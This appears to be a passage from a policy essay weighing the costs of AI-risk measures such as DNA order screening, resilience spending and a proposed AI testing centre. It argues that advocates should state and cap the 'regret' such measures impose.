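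The DNA companies would pay first, and would probably pass much of the cost on to laboratories. If they handled a million orders a year, wrongly flagged 1% and spent an hour reviewing each of those, at $200 an hour, the reviews would cost $2 million. If each flagged order also delayed a laboratory by three days, at $500 a day, the delays would cost another $15 million. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a screening law should limit how long reviews take.

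Screening DNA orders shares some weaknesses with identity checks on cloud customers. An attacker could use a supplier that doesn't screen or split a dangerous sequence among several orders. Honest customers, meanwhile, would have to hand over personal details. Fist and colleagues want Congress to require screening while minimising the burden on legitimate research. A well-designed rule could be low-regret, but some regret would remain if AI adds nothing to the danger and almost nobody tries to misuse synthetic DNA.

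### Who pays for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan treat early warning and DNA screening as forms of resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They write in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies". This is broadly true, but other people pay instead. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals. If each hired one more security specialist for $150,000 a year, the total would be $900 million a year, more than ten times the proposed budget for the testing centre. Patients, insurers and taxpayers would probably pay most of it.

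Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience requires significant investment, new laws and cooperation among many institutions, and that the US government is bad at organising such things. They defend resilience mainly as much less burdensome than trying to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. They may be right, but showing that resilience is no-regret requires comparing it with doing nothing.

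A mandatory screening law would also be partly "extraordinary" in Kapoor and Narayanan's sense, because it would restrict DNA orders before any harm had occurred and burden sellers instead of the people who misuse their products. Kapoor and Narayanan could reasonably reply that checking a few dangerous products restricts people less than controlling a general-purpose technology, but the restriction still needs a justification.

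The best argument for resilience is that much of it addresses existing problems. Criminals already attack hospitals, and better security would help even if AI progress stopped. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have long found software flaws faster than people can, and that defenders learned to use them. They also admit that the early years of internet attacks, when 15-year-olds could shut down major websites, were painful. A government that relies on resilience has to pay for it before the attacks arrive, and some of that money will go to defences that nobody ends up needing.

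### Stating the loss and setting a limit

For most measures, advocates can defend "low regret" at most, and they should say how much regret they mean. Mogensen and Thorstad found that even the researchers who developed robust decision making had given no details of what counts as a small regret. Counting the futures where a measure does well is no substitute for specifying this, because the count implicitly treats all futures as equally likely. An advocate could raise a measure's score from four futures out of five to five out of six just by splitting one favourable future into two.

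Advocates making an honest case for the testing centre might say that it will cost taxpayers $840 million over ten years, and that taxpayers could lose most of this if AI proves harmless. They would compare the centre with other uses of the money as well as with inaction. They would also set limits, such as no power to block a release without a new law, and name the evidence that would justify closing the centre. They should acknowledge the drawback of such limits too, because a centre that can't stop a release is less useful if a model turns out to be dangerous.

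They should also add up the possible losses from all their proposals, because many small regrets could amount to a large one. If each of Fist and colleagues' 23 recommendations wasted $80 million a year in a future with little AI risk, the total would be $1.84 billion a year. These losses would all occur in the same future, so they would not tend to offset one another as unrelated bets do.
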